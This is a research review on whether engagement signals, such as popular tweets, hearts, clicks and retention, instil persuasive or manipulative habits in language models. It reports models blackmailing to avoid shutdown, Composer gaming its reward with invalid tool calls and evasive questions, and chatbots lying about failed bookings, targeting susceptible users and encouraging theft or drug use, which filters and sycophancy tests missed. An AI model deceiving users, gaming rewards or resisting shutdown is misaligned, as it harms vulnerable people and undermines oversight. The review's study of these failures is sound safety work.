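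If the ingredient in question is selection by engagement, random tweets are the right comparison for the difference condition. Compared with them, the effect is moderate for reasoning and small for safety, but this estimate also includes the effect of the tweets being short. The popularity-only contrast removes the difference in length but compares popular tweets with completely ignored ones. Comparing a run on popular tweets of every length with a run on random tweets would isolate selection better than either of these comparisons.

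### What the personality scores show

The personality results attracted the most attention. Xing and colleagues used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test of what a model would do in everyday situations. A model's score for a trait is the share of its answers that are typical of someone high in that trait. When the share of junk in the training data went from 0% to 100%, Llama's agreeableness score fell from 75.3 to 64.3. Its scores rose from 23.7 to 33.0 for Machiavellianism (a readiness to use other people for one's own ends), from 21.9 to 47.0 for narcissism, and from 39.7 to 75.7 for psychopathy.

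About half of the apparent rise in psychopathy, which looks like the most dramatic result, comes from training on tweets at all. The model that saw no tweets scored 2.2. Training on the control set of long, ignored tweets raised the score by 37.5 points, and replacing them with junk added another 36.0. Narcissism fell from 33.5 without tweets to 21.9 with the control tweets, but was higher with junk than with the control.

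These scores are also erratic. The psychopathy score was 39.3 with 20% junk, 29.4 with 50% and 74.1 with 80%. Under the clickbait definition, it rose from 9.3 with 80% junk to 46.1 with 100%. A 37-point change from replacing a fifth of the training text makes it hard to accept the score as a measurement of anything as stable as personality.

The other three models give little support to the alarming reading. The changes from control tweets to junk were:

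| Model | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | −11.0 | +9.3 | +25.1 | +36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −2.3 | −2.3 | +10.1 | +7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | −2.6 | +8.1 | +7.9 | +1.3 |

Machiavellianism, the trait closest to manipulation, fell in two of the four models. In Qwen3 4B it rose from 18.0 to 26.1, but the junk-trained model still scored lower than the comparison version without tweets, which scored 48.0. Agreeableness fell in all four models, but by less than three points in all except Llama.

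A fall in agreeableness doesn't fit well with the idea that engagement text teaches models to flatter. The research on warmth training mentioned earlier links sycophancy to friendlier models. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) builds on that result and finds that warmth training also makes models easier to talk into harmful output. Harmful compliance thus rises after both warmth training and training on junk tweets, even though the tweets lowered models' agreeableness scores. The AdvBench results therefore aren't evidence that junk training made models more sycophantic. More likely, the models lost some of their ability to refuse, since training on ordinary web pages also raised Llama's risk by 14 points.

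Lower agreeableness fits the content of the junk tweets. Classifiers gave them a negative-sentiment score of 0.175, compared with 0.058 for the control tweets, and found more anger, insults and self-references. The audit by Milli and colleagues similarly found that Twitter's ranking favored angry posts. If a model picks up a manner from posts selected for engagement, that manner is probably curt and irritable.

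None of the tests measured sycophancy or persuasion, so the experiment leaves the main question open. A follow-up would need few resources by the standards of the field. A researcher could train the same small models on popular and random tweets of matching length, give them the opening messages that Huang and colleagues collected, and count how often each model flatters the user or tries to prolong the conversation. If web text carries engagement hooks but not flattery, the models trained on popular tweets should try to prolong the conversation more often than the others, but flatter the user no more often.

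Independent replications are hard to find. The closest later work, *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), fine-tuned four models on social media posts to make them better at simulating social media users, on the reasoning that ordinary assistants are too pleasant to do this realistically. The models' scores on a test of how well they match human opinions mostly improved, except in a model that was already specialized in human behavior. The posts weren't selected for high engagement and the test didn't cover reasoning, so the result doesn't contradict Xing and colleagues. Still, a departure from the usual assistant manner can count as damage on one test and as realism on another.

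### Whether habits from pretraining survive

A habit learned from web text would matter little if the rest of training erased it. Xing and colleagues found that further training only partly repaired the Llama model that had trained only on junk. They increased its instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to the 50,000 or so in Alpaca, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They separately tried up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, which worked less well. In the best repaired models, the gap with the model without tweets fell from 20.0 points to 17.3 on the science questions, from 22.9 to 9 on RULER, and from 27.4 to 17.4 on AdvBench.

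Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalized, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Training on C4 was unlikely to repair the damage, since it lowers science accuracy even in an undamaged model. Alpaca is far smaller than a commercial developer's instruction dataset. The order of training was also unusual, because the model trained on the tweets after Llama's full assistant training and then received only light repair training.

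In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) followed the normal training order. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of Li and colleagues' filtered web text, then put them through a late stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The models differed only in their training text about AI systems. One was trained on the ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, to remove documents that discussed AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

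The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI would deceive people, seek power or otherwise work against its developers' intentions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. For 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, Tice and colleagues generated synthetic documents about similar situations, around 2,800 of each kind per scenario. They generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to test whether any effect would spread to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

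On the scenarios with matching documents, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate to 31%, adding stories of bad AI behavior raised it to 51%, and adding stories of good AI behavior lowered it to 9%. On the textbook scenarios, the good stories lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad stories had no effect.

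Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training on 270,000 pairs of responses. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text 34%. The effect of pretraining weakened but remained substantial, with the gap falling from 36 points before post-training to 25 afterward.

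This is good evidence that what a model reads in pretraining can affect its tendencies after realistic, if simple, assistant training. It also fits the mathematics of preference training, in which tendencies that are neither rewarded nor penalized keep their original odds. The safety examples in the post-training data dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test scenarios dealt with deception and power-seeking, so training aimed at those two behaviors might have closed more of the gap. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and they tested models on choices between two written options, which differ greatly from behavior in a conversation.

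After post-training, the model that had read extra stories of bad AI behavior was *less* misaligned than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behavior may be easier to train away from it. If the same holds for clickbait or flattery, removing every example from pretraining might not produce the model least inclined to them. Timing also matters, because some of the models that read these stories only near the end of pretraining stayed more misaligned after post-training.

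*Alignment Pretraining* is not evidence about engagement text, however. Its synthetic documents described how AI systems act and why, and many closely matched the test scenarios. A model trained to answer as an AI assistant can apply such descriptions to itself. Popular posts are mostly about people, so a model would have to carry over their style or attitude to its own behavior as an assistant, which the experiment didn't test. Some scenarios covered sycophancy, but the headline percentages combine it with deception, power-seeking and the other topics.

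Training on ordinary web discussion of AI made the models more misaligned, and engagement ranking may have contributed indirectly by making that discussion gloomier, since negative headlines draw more clicks. No one has tested this connection. If it exists, it would lead to models that expect AI to be treacherous, which is a different problem from models that flatter.

Other research supports the idea that early training leaves traces. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies which found that behavior learned in pretraining is harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that, in models that had learned to refuse certain requests, the last stretch of pretraining text influences how later preference or reinforcement training affects those refusals. Developers who train a model on recent social media posts late in pretraining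 may therefore have more reason for concern than those whose posts are scattered through trillions of earlier tokens.

Habits added after pretraining can be fragile. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) continued training two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which other researchers had trained to behave well, on harmless, unrelated material. The good behavior eroded in both versions, but it lasted better in the one that had first been trained on documents about the desired behavior, though this comes from a single training run. A bad habit that a model picked up late and with little training would be fragile too.

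### What later training can change

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed evidence on how habits learned in pretraining interact with later training. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional dilemma to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for this behavior in Claude 4: safety training had accidentally rewarded it, it had generalized from training on other tasks, or safety training had never covered the situation and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

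They concluded that the misbehavior came largely from a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat, whereas the dilemma required the model to act on its own with software tools. Claude also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were continuing a science fiction story about another machine. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehavior, which counts against the idea that the rewards had caused it.

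If models fall back on what they learned in pretraining, changing what a model has read should change its behavior, and it did. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories, unrelated to blackmail, about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Like Tice and colleagues, they used text about AI, so their results are also evidence that pretraining-style text affects behavior, but not that popular posts do.

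Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test, and the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for declining brought it down to about 3%. Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice worked as well with far less text, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader behavioral audit. Training on near copies of a test could improve a model's score without much changing how it behaves elsewhere.

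These findings suggest that a persuasive habit learned from web text could persist in settings that safety training covers less thoroughly, such as when an agent negotiates by email for its user. In those settings, the model is more likely to fall back on what it learned from the web. Safety training covers ordinary chat most thoroughly, so later training will often act on a habit that shows up there, though raters who enjoy praise may still fail to penalize flattery.

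Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also explains why a team that studies the internal workings of models is now putting more effort into tracing unwanted behaviors to their causes. Connecting a persuasive habit in a finished model to a particular kind of training text would also require this work, which is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

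The outlook is better for failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised post-training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

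This is compatible with Lindsey's pessimism, because a benchmark gives training a definite target, and a model's general character has no such measure. Sycophancy has had public benchmarks for years, so a developer who wants to reduce it can, wherever it came from. Training against agreement and flattery might not reduce pleas to departing users. If a model had learned those pleas from web text, they would be more likely to survive than flattery, which gets most of the attention.

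## Training language models on clicks, reactions and return visits

Popular posts carry the influence of engagement indirectly, because their writers were trying to please other readers. A company that runs a chatbot can train more directly on how users respond to the model's own replies. Williams and colleagues did this with simulated users, and Meta and the chatbot app Chai have done it with real ones. The companies' results depended heavily on which behavior they rewarded.

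### Chai's filter for longer conversations

Chai's users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to hold users' attention without paying annotators. Chai used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which it had fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made the replies bland.

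The training data consisted of 50 million partial conversations from the app's logs. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. In another version, a reply counted as a failure if the user pressed the button to request a different one. Irvine and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to predict these labels from the conversation so far. For each user message, GPT-J then drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

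In live tests, the filter lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of new users active on the thirtieth day, by just over 30%. Irvine and colleagues present the second gain as a result of the first. Their own month-long comparison of three filters with no filter suggests a looser connection:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
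| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Replies can prolong a conversation without giving users a reason to return the next month. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the bottom two rows could be noise, but retention in the first row is probably lower than in either.

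High ratings were also a poor predictor of time spent. Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84% of ratings. A filter trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2% (±2.5 points), while one trained to avoid one-star replies lengthened them by 8.7%.

GPT-J's weights never changed, so it is hard to say where a disposition would be located. Suppose that 10% of GPT-J's drafts end on a teasing question and that the reward model always prefers those. At least one of four drafts would have such an ending $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, of the time, so users would see teasing endings more than three times as often as GPT-J writes them. Anyone testing the app would find this tendency, and by the definition used here the app would have a persuasive disposition, though GPT-J alone would not. Copying GPT-J's weights into another product would not transfer the tendency.

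A filter also chooses only among drafts the language model already writes, so users won't see a plea to stay unless a draft contains one. Irvine and colleagues' filter may have favored wit, flattery or cliffhangers, but they did not analyze how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones.

A later model could still acquire the tendency by training on the filtered replies, because it would learn to produce the kind of reply the filter selected, even without the filter. Irvine and colleagues publicly released their labeled conversations and planned to fine-tune the language model on new ones, alternating with updates to the reward model.

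### AdLlama and the click-through rate

Meta's advertising software includes a tool that suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used reinforcement learning on clicks to change the weights of the model behind this tool. The retrained model is called AdLlama.

An ad's click-through rate (clicks divided by views) depends on its picture, audience and product as well as its wording, so the raw rate is a poor measure of the wording's effect. But advertisers had long been submitting several texts for the same ad, which let Jiang and colleagues compare ads that were identical except for the main text. They used ads with at least 2,000 views each and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred. This gave them about 7 million preference pairs in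 the format that developers normally get from annotators.

They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs. On pairs it had not seen, it picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained the language model with this objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \alpha\, \mathrm{length}(y) \,\big]$$

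Here $x$ is the advertiser's text and $y$ is the rewording. The first two terms are ordinary preference training, with predicted clicks in place of annotators' judgments. The last term penalizes each token by $\alpha$, because without this penalty the model drifted toward longer ads. No term depends on whether the ad is true.

In a ten-week trial in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to an earlier model trained only to imitate curated ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

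Advertisers with AdLlama made no more ads than the others, but they made more versions of each, averaging 19.9 versions in total compared with 16.8. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often, so some of the gain may come from the system having more versions to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues report that, after enough training, the reward score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. They therefore used an earlier version of the model, which they chose with a second reward model and a small round of human ratings.

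Jiang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the ads, and the improvements they suggest for later versions concern creativity, tone and variety. The lack of an accuracy measure is a serious gap because exaggerating a discount is an easy way to win clicks, and they mention that machine-written ads in the earlier model's training data were prone to fabrication. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, which should catch some errors, but they also stood to gain from the clicks. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether any increase in clicks came from better wording or bolder claims.

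AdLlama began as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, a general assistant, and was then trained to write ads, so it doesn't show a commercial system passing persuasive dispositions to a later foundation model. The trial also measured only how well AdLlama wrote ads when asked, not whether it slips sales pitches into answers to ordinary questions.

Converting clicks into preference pairs removes one practical obstacle to training a general assistant on them, since a developer could add the pairs to its training with very little new engineering.

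### Heart reactions as a reward for a general assistant

In a separate project, Meta trained a general assistant on user approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on heart reactions, which people can add to a Meta AI chatbot reply by pressing and holding it. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, while more thumbs-down went with lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that hearts lead to return visits, because someone who already likes the product is more likely both to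 leave a heart and to come back.

The reward model, P[Love], is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that estimates the chance that a reply will get a heart. Its training set had a million examples, with hearts oversampled to make up 10% of them. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing the kind of conversation, since hearts cluster in emotional chat, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals.

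Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drift. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

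| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The larger increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million prompts. Everyone who used that version got the changed assistant, including the great majority who never left a heart.

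The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, and the true uncertainty is wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person can send many.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because only the gaps between scores have meaning in a Bradley-Terry model. If the gaps were similar across prompts, a gap of 0.07 would correspond to a predicted 52% chance that annotators prefer the original assistant, and a gap of 0.25 would correspond to 56%. Helpfulness therefore did fall, but by less than "16% less helpful" suggests.

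The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, though replies did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Nobody had asked for the extra cheer, so it fits the neutral sense of "persuasive disposition". Han and colleagues did not test whether the assistant also agreed with more false claims or praised more bad plans, though the earlier research on warmth training gives some reason to suspect that it did.

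### Why rewarding approval made the assistant say goodbye

Users often end a conversation by leaving a heart. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Most of these users had decided to leave before they read the farewell, but P[Love] captured only the correlation between farewells and hearts. When the assistant was trained to score highly on P[Love], it began to say goodbye unprompted. In one example, it answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the larger weight on P[Love] sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's messages were unclear.

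The reward allowed this because P[Love] scored each reply on its own and did not count the messages a user might have sent next. A goodbye that was slightly more likely to get a heart therefore scored higher than a question that could have led to ten more turns.

Saying goodbye was a fairly ineffective way to collect hearts. Replies containing "bye" rose by 20,800 per million between the original assistant and the version with the larger weight. If each of those farewells raised the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. That estimate is too high, because many of the users who hearted farewells in the training data were leaving anyway. Most of the gain presumably came from the warmer tone.

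Approval, time spent and return visits reward different behavior, though discussions of engagement tend to treat them as one thing. Training on heart reactions pushed Meta's assistant to close conversations. A reward for time spent favors prolonging them, with open questions, unfinished stories or the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when they said goodbye to companion apps. A developer who hears that a model was "optimized for engagement" needs to know which signal the company used before deciding what to test for.

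Return visits are the hardest of the three signals to train on because they happen days or weeks later and no single reply is clearly responsible for them. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are difficult to model, and Irvine and colleagues had to keep each group of users on the same chatbot for a month to measure retention. Companies therefore tend to train on a quicker signal that they hope will predict return visits, though the Chai results show that the connection can be weak.

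*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with endings in another Meta project. Users of Meta's character chatbots usually gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The paper compares this result to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT, to which thumbs-up data had also contributed.

### Predicted hearts as a release test

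Han and colleagues also used P[Love] to forecast how users would react to a new model. They had ten versions of the assistant, none trained directly on heart reactions, answer the same 10,000 prompts. The average P[Love] scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions Meta had observed in live tests. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would be useful for forecasting.

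They propose that the company score a candidate model on the fixed prompts before launch and hold it back if the score has fallen. They recommend doing this only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because P[Love] on its own would "over-weight a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone."

A gate like this screens whole models the way Chai's filter screens replies. Candidate models differ in warmth for accidental reasons, such as a new mix of training data, and the gate would tend to reject the less warm ones. If each release builds on the last, an assistant could become steadily warmer even though no training run had used heart reactions. Someone who examined only the training data would miss this kind of exposure.

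A gate exerts weaker pressure than training because it involves one choice per release rather than thousands of small adjustments. The gate is also only as reliable as its forecast, which Han and colleagues tested on models that had no training incentive to raise the score. A model trained on P[Love] has that incentive and can raise the score by saying goodbye.

### Problems in other products trained on live users

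Nie and colleagues openly aimed to increase engagement. Their models power the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They measured breadth (roughly how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much users interact with them). Meta deployed eight new versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025. Seven improved on the previous version, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

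Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued within ten minutes, but concluded that these were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Besides the problem with endings, users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the thumbs model favored long answers over asking what the user meant. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model could predict reactions by recognizing the type without judging the reply. Nie and colleagues kept two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up, to help choose which sampled replies to use as training examples.

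Version 12 failed by the company's own standard. On user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%, but engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The chat model had also started to overuse emoji. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning that the chat model is exploiting errors in the reward model.

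Over the fifteen versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which resembles the change in Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions. Some other changes were clear improvements. The characters lectured people less, and the rate at which they broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth.

Coding assistants leave less room for flattery, because the user needs the code to work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

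$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, which means that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer. Training on user behavior made this model less pushy, because the reward put a price on bothering people.

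In March 2026, Cursor described a faster version of the process for Composer, its coding agent. The company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, also report two ways Composer gamed the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Training on hearts had halved the number of questions Meta's assistant asked, while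 Composer's reward increased the number it asked. Neither change depended on whether the user needed a question.

GitHub ran into simpler problems with Copilot, its coding assistant. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub first tuned suggestions for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor short and easy ones. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. An early model trained with reinforcement learning padded its code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them.

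*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system that trains a code autocomplete model without ratings. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it takes the code now between those two passages as the correct answer. A second language model trims this to a suitable length, and the autocomplete model trains on the result. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

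A programmer's correction is more informative than a heart reaction because it shows what the reply should have been. It is also less likely to be influenced by charm, since the programmer is responsible for the final code. But if a programmer leaves a mediocre suggestion unchanged, it becomes the next training target. The method would also be hard to apply to personal advice, because users rarely write out the answer they should have received.

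In nearly all cases where the starting model is known, the general model came before the product model. Cursor, for example, built its later Composer models on the open weights of Kimi 2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions is the main exception because it was itself a general assistant, but Han and colleagues do not describe any later model trained from it.

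The successive versions of the model behind Meta's characters are the closest thing to inheritance. Training starts from Llama 3.1 70B, and the examples include replies that models from the same project wrote to recent user messages, so a habit can pass from one version to the next through the data. The users' conversations may carry habits too. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the reward model's input so that emoji could not earn reward directly. The chat model's replies still went from an average of 0.2 emoji to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it was given. The reward model might still have given higher scores to the gushing sentences that emoji tend to accompany, so the experiment doesn't rule out the reward as a cause. If their explanation is right, though, a later developer's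 model could pick up a product's habits from its chat logs, even if the developer never used the product's reward model.

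## Whether seeking approval turns into manipulation

Rewarding models based on user reactions made Meta's assistant say goodbye too early and its characters use too many emoji. These are nuisances, and the companies' published results don't show whether any of their models also began to manipulate people. Training a chatbot on vulnerable users to find out would be hard to justify, so researchers have mostly used simulated users.

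### From an error message to a lie

Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and put it in four settings. It acted as a therapist for people tempted by a harmful habit, made bookings, advised people deciding whether to try something risky, and answered political questions. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

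In one booking conversation, a user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* as an anniversary surprise for their parents. The assistant asks for the date and theater, gets them, and sends a request to the booking tool. The tool returns a database connection error and an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. The user doesn't see the messages between the assistant and the tool.

Before training, the model normally told the user about the error, and the simulated user tended to rate that reply badly. But replies varied between conversations, and those that happened to omit the error tended to get better ratings. Williams and colleagues ranked the conversations by rating, treated the top sixteenth as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the model with KTO, a method that makes replies from the well-rated conversations more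 likely and replies from the badly rated ones less likely. The updated model held a new batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behavior appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The booking assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had never called the tool, or to talk the user out of the purchase, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The false confirmation is manipulation as defined here, because it influences the user by deception, and nobody had requested it. The weather question is harder to recognize as manipulation, since it could be sensible advice in another conversation. It is manipulative here because the model is steering the user away from discovering that the booking failed.

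The model trained as a therapist behaved worse. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether it would be all right to take medication from work and sell it, the model called the plan clever and explained how to hide the theft. Williams and colleagues also found large increases in harmful behavior when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small Llama model.

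### Why a few susceptible users are enough

Most people who ask a therapist for help with an addiction would not reward encouragement to continue it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into susceptible ones, who rated such encouragement highly, and ordinary ones, who preferred sound advice. Each user came with notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept from earlier conversations. These might include a tendency to treat the therapist's words as absolute truth for a susceptible user, or independence for an ordinary one.

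Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. A little arithmetic shows why so small a group can matter. Let $q$ be the share of susceptible users, $g$ the amount by which a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating, and $l$ the amount by which it lowers an ordinary user's. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, harmful replies pay only when

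$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l$$

With $q = 0.02$, $g$ would have to be more than 49 times as large as $l$. A model that can tell the groups apart can gain $g$ from the susceptible users without losing $l$ from the others. The size of the susceptible group then affects how much practice the model gets, but not which strategy scores highest.

The difference is clear in two test conversations with a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days and asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. The same model, this time trained with 10% susceptible users, told him to take the dose when the notes described him as dependent on the therapist's guidance, but praised his three days and suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

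The model could identify susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and ordinary users liked blue, and the model learned to use the color. In another, the opening information was identical, and the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of those conversations with susceptible users and 20% with ordinary ones, so its mistakes harmed some people who would never have rewarded the behavior.

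This kind of targeting is a particular risk when models learn from users, because a user's messages and stored history describe the person who will give the rating. A paid annotator usually compares replies to someone else's prompt, which contains no information about the annotator.

### Safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data, but the therapist's harmful behavior did not fall much, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the screening worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned a subtler harmful behavior, nudging users away from making them.

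The screening model let many of the nudges through, even though its input included the failed tool calls and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. Manipulation that a filter misses stays in the training data, and the ratings continue to reward it.

A developer would not have noticed the problem from standard tests either. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In another, it comments on a poem, argument or solution that the user claims to like or to have written. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on these tests, and the therapist model that had targeted 2% of users scored the same. Adding safety examples improved the models' test scores, but the therapist model still gave harmful advice.

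The harmful behavior also appeared outside the exact situations used in training, which makes the test results more surprising. A model trained only to advise people about risky choices also lied about failed bookings. But the tests contained no tool errors to hide and no users whose profiles suggested they were susceptible. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations from the training distribution, which only the developer can do.

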